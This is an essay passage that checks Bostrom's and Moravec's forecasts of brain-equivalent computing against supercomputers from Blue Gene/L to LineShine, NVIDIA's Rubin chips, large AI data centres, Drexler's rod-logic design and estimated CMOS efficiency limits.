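TOP500 (2005) put IBM's Blue Gene/L at 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second in June 2005. By November the machine had doubled in size and reached 2.8 × 10^14, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) called it the only system ever to exceed 10^14. Bostrom had forecast that computers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008. But in a postscript of August 2000, he reported that IBM expected its Blue Gene machine to exceed 10^15 by about 2005, and Blue Gene/L reached little more than a quarter of that speed.

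Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine past 10^17, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). TOP500 (2018) gives its speed that June as 1.2 × 10^17. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak slightly above that in 2016 but reached only 9.3 × 10^16 when tested. Both 2016 and 2018 fall within Bostrom's forecast of 2015 to 2024.

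| Machine | List | Operations per second (64-bit) | Processor cores | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 65,536 | 0.7 MW | 1.9 × 10^8 |
| Summit | June 2018 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2.3 million | 8.8 MW | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 13.8 million | 42 MW | 5.2 × 10^10 |

From Bostrom's starting figure for December 1997 to Summit, the speed of the fastest computer doubled about every 15 months, midway between the 12 and 18 months he had assumed. Since Summit, it has doubled only about every 23 months. TOP500 (2026) ranks LineShine, in Shenzhen, first at 22 times Bostrom's high figure. LineShine still led in November, when 27 machines could perform at least 10^17 operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

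These machines run Linpack faster than many other programs because Linpack reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test that spends much more of its time fetching data. LineShine leads that ranking too, but at 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second, a hundredth of its Linpack speed, so no computer has yet reached 10^17 on HPCG. A brain simulation would probably be closer to HPCG than to Linpack, since it has to look up the strength of a different synapse for almost every signal.

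### Where the speed came from

LineShine is about 16,000 times faster than Blue Gene/L was in June 2005. It has 210 times as many cores, and each core can perform 128 operations per clock cycle, compared with 4 for Blue Gene/L's. Its clock is only about twice as fast. Bostrom anticipated this use of parallelism. He wrote in 1998 that a brain-like computation could be split among many moderately fast processors, and in 2000 that Blue Gene would get its power from "massive parallelism".

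The same 16,000-fold gain is also the product of efficiency and power, since LineShine performs 270 times as many operations per joule as Blue Gene/L and draws 59 times as much power. Better efficiency accounts for most of the improvement, but on Blue Gene/L's power LineShine would be slower than Summit.

The efficiency came largely from smaller transistors. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest AI accelerator (a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic), has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, each around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. That is 35,000 times as many transistors as the Pentium III had in 1999. On average, each transistor has a square of silicon 69 nanometres across. In the 1996 articles that Moravec described, engineers worried about making single features as small as 100 nanometres.

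AI chips have also gained speed by using less precise numbers. A neural network adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and small rounding errors mostly cancel out. Some networks work well with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so a simple 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates for this step and a 16-bit one needs 256. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin chip performs about 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 on 4-bit numbers.

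At constant precision, recent progress looks much slower. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, at 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Rubin performs 1.7 × 10^12 per joule, based on the 2.3-kilowatt power figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. At 16 bits, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but only about 25% more efficient.

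### A current chip, a rod-logic processor and a brain

The table compares Drexler's benchmark processor with Rubin and the brain. Rubin's energy use is based on NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips, which performs 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second. The 100 megawatts include power for the equipment around the chips. The figures for the brain are based on an assumed power use of 20 watts and volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres.

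| | Rod-logic processor (calculated) | NVIDIA Rubin (maker's specification) | Human brain (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an operation | Processor instruction | 4-bit floating-point operation | Bostrom's "ops" |
| Operations per joule | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Operations per second in a cubic centimetre | 1.6 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^16 (bare silicon); 1.7 × 10^12 (whole rack) | 8 × 10^10 to 8 × 10^13 |
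| Power for one brain-equivalent, 10^14 to 10^17 ops | 6 milliwatts to 6 watts | 7 watts to 7 kilowatts | 20 watts |

The bare-silicon density assumes a chip 0.775 millimetres thick, the usual thickness of a wafer. The rack density assumes 72 chips, with their memory, wiring and cooling, in a cabinet of about 1.5 cubic metres.

Even the figure for Rubin's speed depends on how one counts. NVIDIA gives 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second for training a network and 5 × 10^16 for running one. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* describes the higher number as "sparse", meaning that it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. HWCooling gives 2.5 × 10^16 without these skipped multiplications. The choice changes the results by less than half, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the table.

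An instruction and a 4-bit operation require very different amounts of work. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and the benchmark processor has a million interlocks, each of which does the work of a transistor. If a designer built multipliers from them and allowed ten times as many parts for control, the processor could do more than 300 multiplications per clock cycle instead of one instruction. The table may therefore understate rod logic's advantage by a factor of hundreds.

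The comparison may also overstate rod logic's advantage, because nobody has built the processor. By Drexler's figures, rod logic would execute 1,200 times as many instructions per joule as Rubin performs 4-bit operations. If each gate lost 1,000 times as much energy as he calculated, which was his critics' highest estimate, the ratio would be about 5. The advantage in density is harder to dismiss. An interlock is about 2.5 nanometres across, and rod logic fills a volume, whereas a chip uses a thin layer near the surface of the silicon.

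Four-bit operations are a reasonable match for what Bostrom counted in the brain, because one 4-bit multiplication can weight one signal. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. On this measure, a single Rubin chip runs at 350 times his low figure and about a third of his high one.

A Rubin chip cannot hold a brain's synapses in its fast memory, because 5 × 10^14 synaptic strengths at 4 bits each fill 250 terabytes and the chip has at most 0.288. Bostrom had expected speed to be the bottleneck, because computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has about one byte for every 117,000 operations per second. The site can read 8 × 10^17 bytes per second from its fast memory, and fetching a strength for every signal in one brain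 takes 2.5 × 10^16 bytes per second. It could therefore simulate about 32 brains in real time at Bostrom's higher level of detail, using about 3 megawatts for each. Its arithmetic speed alone would suggest 14,000 brains at 7 kilowatts each.

### Power, money and floor space

The largest collections of such chips are in AI data centres, which rarely appear on the TOP500 list. One of these, Colossus 2 in Memphis, contains chips that SpaceXAI owns and uses alongside Anthropic and Cursor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Colossus 2* (2026) that the data centre can perform 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, which is 22,000 times Bostrom's high figure for the brain. Its computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts, and the site has cost about $35.8 billion.

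In November 2026 the largest AI data center by power was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The figures exclude the power for the cooling itself, which can add 20 to 40 percent at peak.

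This growth has been much faster than the improvement in chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the efficiency of such chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At those rates, capacity grows about elevenfold in two years, and efficiency accounts for only a factor of 1.7. The rest comes from buying more chips and supplying them with more power.

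Bostrom did not foresee spending on this scale. In 1998 he mentioned a $94 million supercomputer that would perform 3 × 10^12 operations per second, and concluded that even massive extra funding would bring only a modest increase in computing power in the short term. Colossus 2 cost 380 times as much. It also performs nearly two million times as many operations per second per dollar, although part of that gain comes from counting 8-bit operations.

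These machines take up a lot of room. Summit covered two tennis courts, according to Yicai Global's *US Supercomputer Summit Surpasses Sunway TaihuLight of China to Top 500 List*. Epoch AI's account of Colossus 2 implies at least 440,000 processors. At 72 to a rack, they would fill about 6,100 racks, or around 9,000 cubic metres, not counting aisles, chillers and the gas turbines across the Mississippi border that power the site. If rod logic worked as Drexler calculated, one cubic centimetre of his processors, slowed down to avoid overheating, would use 60 kilowatts and execute 1.8 × 10^21 instructions per second, roughly matching Colossus 2.

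Data-centre owners have had little financial reason to want such efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, Colossus 2 would use about $4 billion of electricity over the same period, so chips that halved its consumption would save its owner only about 5 percent of the total cost. Efficiency is worth more when a site cannot get enough power at any price.

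### How much further silicon can improve

Ho and colleagues also estimated the most efficient processor that engineers could build with CMOS. They added the two main costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy lost in switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire per transistor, and V is the supply voltage. For each quantity they chose a range they thought the best possible chip might reach.

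| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| Energy to switch a transistor (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of a metre of wire (C) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Wire per transistor (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Better transistors alone would therefore save at most about half the energy. Wires are hard to improve because their capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007 and thinner wires have more resistance.

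Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, give or take a factor of about five. Rubin could still improve about 170-fold by its 16-bit figures, or about 310-fold by its 4-bit figures, before reaching that level. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, that would take 20 to 22 years.

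A chip at this limit would perform 10^17 operations per second on 21 watts, close to the power a human brain uses. Silicon might then reach the energy efficiency that the forecasters wanted from molecular machines, although it would fall short of Drexler's figure for rod logic.

The calculation depends heavily on the guesses for N and V, which nobody can check without building such chips. It also leaves out carbon nanotubes, reversible circuits and designs that compute inside memory, so it does not show that computing in general must stop improving at that point.

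### What the forecasts needed from hardware

Bostrom's published forecast required only a total number of operations per second, from any hardware, molecular or conventional. Moravec's also required a low price. Colossus 2 cost about $1,600 for every 10^14 8-bit operations per second, which is close to the $1,000 he had in mind in 1998, after adjusting for inflation. But an 8-bit operation does less than many of the instructions he counted, and he was forecasting home computers, not shares of a data centre's capacity.

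The software came from backpropagation, a method that Bostrom had doubted. It trains a neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting that connection slightly. Bostrom wrote that it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he expected researchers to need learning rules closer to the brain's. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections on silicon chips.

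Training also explains why AI developers want machines so much faster than a brain. A brain that performs 10^17 operations per second performs about 6 × 10^25 in its first twenty years. Colossus 2 could perform that many in eight hours at full speed, though real programs run slower than that.

The arguments from speed and uploading required fast individual minds as well as a large total of computing power. Each of Bostrom's uploads had to run about a million times faster than a person. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site could run one brain simulation at about 32 times human speed if it had to fetch every synaptic strength from memory for each signal. The same site could run far more than 32 copies of one mind at ordinary speed if the copies shared their synaptic strengths, because it could use each fetched strength for all of them. AI companies already do this when they answer many users at once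 with a single network. Present hardware therefore favours many identical minds over one very fast mind, unless someone can put much more memory beside the circuits that use it.
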